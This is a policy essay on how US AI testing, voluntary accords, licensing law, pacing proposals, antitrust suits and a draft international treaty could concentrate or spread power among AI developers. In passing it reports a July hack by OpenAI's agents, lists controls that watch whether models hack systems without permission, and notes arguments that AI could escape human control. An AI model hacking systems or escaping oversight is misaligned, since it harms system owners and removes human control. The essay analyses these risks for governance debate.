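Dean Ball worried most about the testing that Trump's June order set up. The order told officials to design a scheme by 1 August that would let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The director of the NSA, America's electronic spying agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The NSA also administers the benchmarks used to assess models' hacking abilities. Those benchmarks are classified, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains.

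Ball discussed the scheme on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution on 20 June, just after announcing his move to OpenAI. According to the programme's summary of the episode, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he spent much of the conversation warning against a government monopoly on frontier AI, and the secret testing alarmed him more than the dispute over Anthropic's contracts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) reports his concern that the line between regulator and customer can blur when the overseers are large, secretive agencies.

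Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in other countries' computer networks. A tester worried about public safety would want the developer to remove or restrict that ability, while a spy might want to keep it for their agency's use. The NSA employs both. If the agency got every leading model a month early and could use what it found, it would have hacking tools that the public, and perhaps other parts of the government, didn't know existed.

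Secrecy could also give some developers an advantage over others. Under the order, officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they have discretion over what each developer learns. A large company with cleared staff could discuss a failed test in detail. A start-up without cleared staff might learn only that its model had failed, and couldn't ask outside experts to check the result.

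This is a plausible route to concentrated power, but thirty days of access for testing gives the agency much less control than owning the model would. The developer still decides how to build its next model and can refuse to take part. Some secrecy is also sensible, since publishing a test of how to attack a power grid could help an attacker. The arrangement would be safer if the testers worked separately from the agency's hackers and if legislators with clearances could inspect the results.

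The Commerce Department already ran a voluntary testing programme. OpenAI and Anthropic were members, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to join, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). A voluntary review can still change a product. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, reported that OpenAI altered its plans in discussions with officials before going ahead with a release, but Altman did not specify the changes. In September, Altman called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model "a productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The public could not judge whether officials had asked for better safeguards or for something useful to themselves.

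Companies influence officials too. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but cancelled the event, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* noted that the final order's 30-day limit was shorter than some in the industry had expected. Start-up founders who could not reach the president by phone did not have the same chance to object.

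### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems without permission.
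- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both.

No law enforces any of this, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common test or a government-appointed auditor. An auditor who wants to keep a client may be reluctant to fail it, and a company that ignores a bad report risks embarrassment but not a fine. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the companies' instructions as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

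The accord doesn't stop anyone else from building AI. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, Amazon's founder and executives of the software company Palantir attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop shared standards, which they said might eventually become law. If that happens, future competitors will have to follow rules first drafted by six large companies.

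The same day, Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. His term covers ordinary AI, so legislators who want to ban superintelligence as the Statement's signatories use the word will need a separate definition.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, became Director of National Intelligence in August. He oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so his appointment adds to Ball's worry about testing. But the force is a coordinating body and will not build AI itself, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Trump also said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies,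 according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief and a former managing partner of Andreessen's investment firm. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, they report to the president and his chief of staff and have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what the federal government should do. Under their charter, they are to consider how the government can respond better to AI incidents "under existing authorities", meaning powers Congress has already granted.

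Ferguson's position is awkward. His commission would normally investigate if AI companies used their standards meetings to shut out rivals, but he now also helps run a body meant to keep American AI ahead.

### What a court would require

A president who wanted to license AI models openly would face more legal obstacles than one who preferred private letters. Mark and Scher, who think licensing can be sound policy, examine those obstacles in their 2025 paper. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders want to stop the race to superintelligence, so he and Mark have no wish to exaggerate the difficulties.

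Congress would probably have to act before an agency could license AI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is such a question, and they find no existing agency with the power to do it.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech also matters, because courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech when people use it to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher therefore expect it to cover training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, since these are billions or trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that no human can read as an argument. Text that a person produces with a model probably counts as that person's speech.

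If a court applied the First Amendment, it would treat a licensing requirement as a "prior restraint", meaning that the government restricts expression before it happens. Courts allow this if the licensing system has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. The scheme might not need these safeguards if it regulated models without regard to the ideas they express. If officials banned particular content, such as instructions for making biological weapons, they would have to show that they had a compelling reason and that the rule was narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher think national security could provide that reason.

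Secrecy orders would be much harder to defend. Under nuclear law, some private research is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. To impose the same rule on AI researchers and enforce it before publication, the government would have to show that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The Supreme Court applied a standard of this kind in 1971, when it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a lower court did stop a magazine from printing a supposed recipe for the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher doubt that predictions about future AI would meet this standard without hard evidence.

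The government can still classify its own tests, choose its suppliers or ask a company for a favour. The Supreme Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials cannot legally threaten private companies in order to suppress speech, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill might not want to sue.

### Private favours and public rules

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are all in the testing programme and all signed the accord, so opponents of restriction can argue that government involvement of any kind narrows the field of developers. But these companies were leading developers before officials invited them, so their presence doesn't prove that the government made them powerful. A capable company that lost its place because officials shut it out would be better evidence. Anthropic comes closest, but it got its model back in less than three weeks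 and signed the accord in September.

Supporters of a public statute can draw the opposite lesson, because a licensing law with all four safeguards would have forced officials to publish a standard, show promptly that Anthropic's models failed it, and defend the decision before a judge. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the power to block a model should belong to a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security warns that if the government refuses to consider broader safety rules, one-off private orders may be its only option.

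This second reading is more persuasive, but a statute alone doesn't guarantee openness. The June letter was probably based on a public statute, and Congress exempted most decisions under that law from the usual procedures for public comment and judicial review so that officials could act fast. Mark and Scher want similar shortcuts for an AI regulator. They calculate that the White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comment another 30 to 60, and a final review 90 more. Several new models might appear during those seven months or more. But public comment is one of the few ways to discover that a rule favours a particular company. A law could let officials suspend a dangerous model immediately and still require them to publish their reasons and face a judge within, say, 30 days.

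A new licence would also leave officials' existing powers in place. An official who disliked a company could lose a court case over its licence and then cancel its government contracts. Legislators could reduce this risk by making the licensing process the only way to block a model on safety grounds, except in a short emergency.

If any government involvement narrows the field, a public licensing law should leave fewer serious competitors even when its standards are clear and applicants can appeal. If open rules instead restrain officials, rejected developers should sometimes win those appeals, companies with similar models should get similar decisions, and officials should send fewer private orders than before. Counting companies wouldn't be enough to show which is true, because rising training costs could drive some out under either system. Researchers would learn more by comparing developers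 just above and just below a law's threshold.

They could also study the Anthropic order directly by trying the same methods of misuse on rival models available in June. If those models were just as vulnerable and their makers received no letter, the case for favouritism would be strong. A judge or inspector with a security clearance could make that comparison and publish the result without revealing how to break into the models. The letter, the agreement that ended the suspension and the number of similar letters would also be useful evidence.

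## Whether a slowdown preserves the leaders' advantage or lets rivals catch up

A slowdown can help the leading companies even if officials treat every developer alike. If all developers stop at once, the leader keeps its lead and can spend the time selling a better product than anyone else has. But if only the leader slows down, or if other companies are allowed to reach its level, its rivals catch up.

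### A six-month gap

Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability six months after the leader, and a slowdown lasts a year. The table measures progress in months of work at normal speed.

| During the year | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap at the end | When the follower reaches the leader's starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 | 12 | 6 | After 6 months |
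| Every developer freezes | 0 | 0 | 6 | After 18 months |
| Everyone works at half speed | 6 | 6 | 6 | After 12 months |
| Only the leader works at half speed | 6 | 12 | 0 | After 6 months |
| A ceiling holds at the leader's level | 0 | 6 | 0 | After 6 months |

The freeze leaves the gap unchanged, but customers wait a year longer for an alternative to the leader's present model. If everyone slows to half speed, customers wait six months longer. If only the leader slows, the follower needs the full year to catch up and would then move ahead if the slowdown continued. Under the ceiling, the follower catches up after six months, and both companies stay at that level for the rest of the year.

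These figures assume that both companies normally improve at the same speed, that the rule stops all the work it covers, and that the leader gains nothing from waiting. A real leader would gain a lot from waiting. It could sign long contracts with hospitals and banks, which wouldn't change suppliers as soon as a rival matched its model. It could order the chips for its next training run, or test new ideas on small models and keep the results secret. If it saved up three months' worth of improvements under a ceiling, it would be about three months ahead again soon after the ceiling was lifted. When Anthropic postponed training its next model in late 2026, it continued small-scale internal research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

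A ceiling also helps followers only if it is high enough. The campaign group PauseAI wants to pause work on the largest general models until developers can prove new ones safe. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes limits that include 10^25 training operations and abilities beyond GPT-4's, both of which the leading companies passed long ago. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill also starts at 10^25 operations. If a law applied such limits only to new models, the leaders could keep selling their existing ones and nobody else could build anything as good. A low ceiling therefore works much like a freeze, unless the leaders also have to withdraw their best models.

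PauseAI, by contrast, worries that a pause might give many less careful companies time to catch up, so it wants the pause to last until safety is proven. It also points out that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. A one-year pause would add only about 32%, but the richest companies could buy the most chips when it ended.

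### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They wanted an international agreement because they doubted that one company could slow down alone.

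Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives his two main reasons, which were that AI systems had begun to shorten the time between generations of models and that the July hack by OpenAI's agents had exposed weak safeguards. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give independent evaluators almost the same access as employees.
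- Democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together.
- The United States would seek an agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also called xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces. Admitting evaluators doesn't by itself slow development, so this did not change the gap between companies.

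Susan Rice, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, proposed a true freeze that month. She wanted the United States and China to negotiate a halt to training and releasing new models until both could ensure that leading systems would stay under human control, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks before training, internal use and release, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait. Models would also have to meet safety standards that depended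 on their capabilities, and officials could stop the training or release of a model that fell short, Mynavi News explains. This resembles licensing, though companies might not need permission for every model.

On its own, Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

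Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their proposal for a rising capability ceiling. They argued that even a perfectly obedient system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI decided to publish its progress on perplexity, the measure of text prediction it would use to set the ceiling, although the figures are commercially sensitive. If other developers did the same, outsiders could judge the gaps between them without waiting for new products.

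| Call | Kind of restriction | Who would decide | Likely effect on a six-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | International agreement to slow automated research | Governments | None if everyone slows equally |
| Amodei's essay, September | Voluntary evaluators, then pacing under government supervision, then an agreement with China | Companies at first, governments later | None at first; later it depends on who slows |
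| Rice's proposal, September | Freeze by treaty | The American and Chinese governments | None, but followers wait longer to match today's best models |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, November | Voluntary pacing | Anthropic | Narrows it if rivals carry on |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | A softer form of licensing, with a compulsory wait | A government agency | Narrows it if followers are exempt |
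| OpenAI's proposal, November | Rising capability ceiling | Leading developers at first | Narrows it while the ceiling holds |

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it affects a leader more than a follower. If a company made no progress while its newest model waited, a 90-day wait would use up a six-month lead (about 180 days) in two generations of models, a 60-day wait in three, and a 14-day wait in about 13. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei's law would also cover companies near the frontier, so a close follower might have to wait too and would then gain nothing.

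Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) called the 14-day commitment wholly inadequate. The waits would add up to 84 days over the six further generations he used as an example. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would erase nearly half of it. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

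Outsiders can't verify how much Anthropic gave up because, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule. The post's author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. A company can therefore keep gaining customers while it slows its research.

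### Companies behind the frontier

Smaller developers objected soon after the September calls. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the one-year freeze in the table, the institute would need 18 months instead of six to match what those companies sell now.

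Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission member, said that rivals shut out of a market must sell themselves to a leader or close. A slow licensing review could put a follower in a similar position, because it would have to keep paying its staff while the leader earned money from its existing model.

Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, criticised "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown". He said it would lock in the advantage of those with the most compute, capital and ways to reach customers. Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, recommended scepticism whenever a company seeks regulation that "protects its market position". These smaller companies would themselves gain if only the leaders slowed down.

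These objections apply most clearly to Rice's freeze. Amodei had asked for a slower pace. A rule that slowed only the leaders would help Bellamy, but if the leaders persuaded everyone to work at half speed, Bellamy would wait six months longer. Smaller companies therefore have good reason to ask who must slow down and by how much.

### Catching up with fewer chips

In the table, the follower has enough compute to reproduce the leader's work six months later. Many of the companies Frosst worries about have much less compute, but they could still catch up with a leader that stopped if they kept finding ways to train models more efficiently.

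Suppose that the leader stops after training a model with C operations, and that the compute needed for an equally good model halves every T months. After t months a rival needs C × 2^(−t/T) operations. If the rival has a share s of the leader's compute, it reaches parity after

t = T × log₂(1/s)

months. For a rival with 10% of the compute, log₂(10) is about 3.3, so it needs 3.3 halvings. A rival with 1% needs 6.6.

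*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI later estimated a sixfold improvement each year, or a halving about every 4.6 months.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Rival with 10% of the compute | Rival with 1% of the compute |
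|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
| Halving every 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Halving every 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| Sixfold improvement a year | 15 months | 31 months |

A one-year ceiling is too short for any of these rivals to catch up. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls to about 35% of its starting level in a year, so only a company with at least a third of the leader's compute could catch up in that time. At the sixfold rate, about 17% would be enough. A short ceiling therefore mainly helps other large developers, and small ones would need it to last for years.

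All the figures in the table could be too low, because researchers measured past progress while the leading companies were contributing to it. If those companies stopped looking for better methods, or stopped publishing them, progress might be half as fast, which would double every figure. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs, and a rival that starts with less efficient methods needs more progress to catch up.

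The figures could also overstate how long the rival would take to catch up if it can buy more chips. If its compute doubled every year while the compute needed to catch up halved every eight months, a rival starting with 10% of the compute needed would catch up in about 16 months, and one starting with 1% in about 32. It might also learn a good deal by studying the answers the leader's models give.

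The more a pause does to stop dangerous progress, the more it preserves the leaders' advantage, because the rule itself could prevent rivals from catching up. PauseAI supports pausing relevant algorithmic improvements as well as large training runs, since better methods could make smaller models dangerous. It admits that a pause on algorithms would be harder to enforce than limits on compute, because officials can trace hardware more easily than software. If enforcement worked, a rival with 10% of the leader's compute would still lack the means to match it years later.

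### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They also cite the July letter as evidence that coordination began earlier.

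The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask Congress for regulation. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court took a similar view in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), when it rejected engineers' claim that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

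Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs therefore need to show an agreement, and four executives saying similar things on the same day may not amount to one. The plaintiffs must also show harm, which is difficult because the defendants have continued to release better models, and Altman's most specific promise was about evaluators, who don't make a subscription worse.

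Antitrust law sometimes lets companies restrict competition when a useful joint project requires it. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe qualify and can increase output. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* contrasts his view with that of John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Bergmayer thinks the AI companies weakened their position by talking about slower progress, because competition economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output. They could have agreed on safety tests and let any delays follow from the testing.

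European regulators have punished companies for agreeing to hold back an improvement. Carmakers that had cooperated on cleaner exhaust systems agreed not to exceed the legal requirements, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies could argue that slowing their race would protect the public, whereas the carmakers held back a benefit to public health. A subscriber could answer that a delayed model might have helped to cure a disease.

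The suit is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, and on 27 October the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). By 16 November the judge had denied the request to separate (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That ruling did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything, and the class action was still only proposed.

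AI companies also face a lawsuit from the other direction. On 12 November, nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze advanced AI development by the same four companies and Meta, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026).

### Public rules and private agreements

Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem and, in his September essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety.

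Current and former antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both views and compares AI with cybersecurity. In 2014 American authorities reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats, but that statement doesn't clearly cover an agreement on how fast to develop a product or when to release it.

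Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss safety in private can easily move on to discussing release dates, which affect what each can charge.

Supporters of regulation can accept this criticism and still want a slowdown. When Congress makes the rule, companies don't choose the pace or who takes part. Legislators can also hear from customers and from companies behind the leaders. Carlsmith considers it an ordinary task of government to solve coordination problems that companies won't solve themselves. The plaintiffs in *Buist* also accept this distinction between legislation and an agreement among companies.

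But a public freeze would preserve the leaders' advantage just as well as a private one, so making the rule public answers Frosst's objection but not Bellamy's. A legislature can, however, treat leaders and followers differently. No leading company has much reason to sign an agreement that slows only itself, but Congress could cap capabilities at the leader's level and let everyone else catch up.

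Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei's proposed law would depend too heavily on the regulator. He said Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's proposal would divide authority to some extent. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that states should be "free to go further in most areas" than federal law, and that companies should still have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness. These provisions would let state legislators and courts act if the federal agency became too friendly with the leaders, but would do less to stop the agency from treating a company unfairly.

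A leader can also slow down without any agreement, using its advantage over rivals to do safety work. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". He thinks it centralises power less than collective restraint does, because nobody has to force other developers to comply. But a leader that slows down for longer than its lead lets a rival overtake it, so a company three months ahead can spend only three months on safety work before it must race again.

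### Time for checks on power

Supporters of a slowdown hope that courts, legislatures and regulators will use the extra time to prepare for more capable AI. The current pace leaves them very little time. By Mark and Scher's figures, a new American regulation can take seven or eight months to pass the usual reviews. A one-year slowdown would be long enough for one such regulation, with about four months left over, but Anthropic's six weeks would be too short for even the first review.

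The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, an outside evaluator, assess its models and safety practices, and that in November METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Before that, outsiders had to rely largely on engineers' estimates of their own productivity. If evaluators can measure this speedup regularly, competition authorities may get some warning before automated research lets one company pull away from its rivals.

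Besides safety testing, the most important checks on power would require inspectors to look for secret loyalties in military AI systems and legislators to decide who may use the strongest models and for what. A slowdown gives them time for this work but doesn't ensure that they do it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Trump calling fears of an AI takeover a "HOAX". A year's delay under a government that opposes regulation might produce few new checks.

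Leading companies may use the same year more effectively than their rivals. Anthropic moved staff to security work during its delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This protects the public by making it harder for criminals or foreign spies to steal a model, but it also helps protect the company's lead, because rivals can use stolen models to catch up. Anthropic was also replacing outside software with its own for security. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell when investors learned how much Claude had sped up the work, according to Mynavi News. A developer that trains no new model for a year could still use its existing one to enter other industries.

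Opponents of an American slowdown worry most about China. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-year freeze that China ignored would use up a twelve-month lead and turn a six-month lead into a six-month deficit. His own proposals would use up much less of the lead, and he wants tighter chip export controls to help offset the loss. Mowshowitz agrees that America's lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the September proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing its guest list.

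A Chinese developer might not race ahead if it believed the Americans would wait. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The first country has a reason to race if it expects its rival to, but if it expects the rival to wait, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race whatever the other does, and Trump's remarks give Beijing a reason to doubt that Washington would wait. Each government would also need some way to check what the other was doing.

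Letting rivals catch up doesn't always put power in safer hands. The United Arab Emirates, an authoritarian state, backs Bellamy's institute. A ceiling that helped the institute catch up with OpenAI would make the market more competitive, and the institute's open-source tools could help developers everywhere. But the ceiling could also give the UAE's government better AI for watching its citizens than it would otherwise have had by then. Legislators who want to spread power would therefore need to consider which rivals are catching up as well as how many.

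## Whether international enforcement needs a dangerous central power

If only American developers slow down, Chinese developers catch up, and if both slow down, developers elsewhere eventually catch up. Most plans to stop superintelligence therefore ultimately call for an international agreement, which somebody has to enforce. If a national regulator treats a company unfairly, the company can go to court or lobby for a new law. But a country that objects to an international enforcer may have nobody to appeal to, especially if the enforcer is a government with one of the world's strongest armies.

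### The missing neutral approver

Within one country, Carlsmith favours a regulator that approves AI systems without building any, but he doubts that rival states could copy this arrangement. Suppose the United States wants to train a more capable model and must first convince an international body that the model is safe. The body's staff need to know how the model works. Some of them are Chinese, or may secretly work for China, so American officials assume that anything they tell the staff will reach the Chinese government. Chinese officials likewise assume that anything they disclose will reach the American government.

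Each government may also suspect the other of running a hidden AI programme. Any method that leaked from the international body would speed up such a programme, so the approval process for new models could shorten how long the pause kept people safe.

Governments could make leaks harmless by sharing all their methods, but the leading country would lose its lead, and separate national efforts could easily merge into one project. One country or alliance could instead become strong enough to impose the restriction on everyone else while approving its own work. It would keep its secrets, but nobody could overrule it. Governments could also approve no work at all, but Carlsmith thinks they would be less likely to accept a ban with no way to end it. He mentions AI-assisted checks as a possible compromise. These would require a system that could assess a safety case without revealing the secrets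 in it to either side.

Carlsmith is especially worried about restraint that a dominant power imposes by force, even if that power is democratic. He cites a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Such a coalition could also enforce limits on AI development, though Amodei was not writing mainly about safety.

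Carlsmith works for Amodei at Anthropic, so he is hardly repeating his employer's view on this point. But Anthropic would lose a great deal from a global halt, which is a reason to treat Carlsmith's doubts about one with some caution. Despite these doubts, he wants governments to prepare now so that they can stop development if the evidence shows that they must, and he thinks even a few extra years would be valuable.

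He leaves open whether international restraint would concentrate power more than unrestrained development would. A delay could give legislators time to protect checks and balances, and it could stop one country from racing to military supremacy. Even governments that don't fear losing control of AI might join to prevent such a race. But the distribution of power could easily get worse during a pause, whereas safety research rarely goes backwards, and it is harder to tell when a society is ready.

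Carlsmith's problem arises only when somebody wants to approve a more capable system. Inspectors who enforce a halt have to find chips and check how people use them, much of which they can do without learning how to build a better model. The pressure towards a single project or a dominant state should therefore be weaker during a ban than when governments try to end it.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would put the Statement on Superintelligence into practice. Its four authors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They call their numbers best guesses and admit that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

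The treaty would limit the computing that developers use for training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or add more than 10^23 operations of training to a model that existed before the treaty.
- A developer that wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both agree in writing.
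- Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations without asking.

The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it. People could keep using those models, so the limit would protect today's leading developers much as a freeze would.

The treaty would give governments 120 days to place every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of a small private cluster could train a modest model but would struggle to train a forbidden one. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse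 to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, though they call this "normally a bad idea". Scientists could not look for ways to make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, or design more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases or driving cars, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and a technical body would track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

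An Executive Council would run all this, with the United States and China as its first members. It would appoint the head of the technical body, who could tighten or loosen the limits in an emergency for up to 30 days. After that, changes would need the Council's approval. If a country seemed about to build superintelligence, members would normally try diplomacy and sanctions first. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" against that country, whether or not it had signed the agreement. These actions range from sabotaging computers to bombing data centres.

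### What governments could do with these powers

Scher and colleagues give a precedent for nearly every article. The table compares some of the treaty's powers with those precedents.

| Power | Existing parallel | What would be new | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing inspectors in data centres | Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants | A foreign rival can veto a training run | Blocking harmless models or stealing methods |
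| Tracking chips and controlling sales | American export controls on chips | One register covers every large cluster in member states, and the Council may be able to switch chips off remotely | Cutting off a country for unrelated political reasons |
| Forbidding research | Secrecy laws for nuclear weapons | The rules cover a large civilian field whose members publish openly | Stretching the definition to silence a critic |
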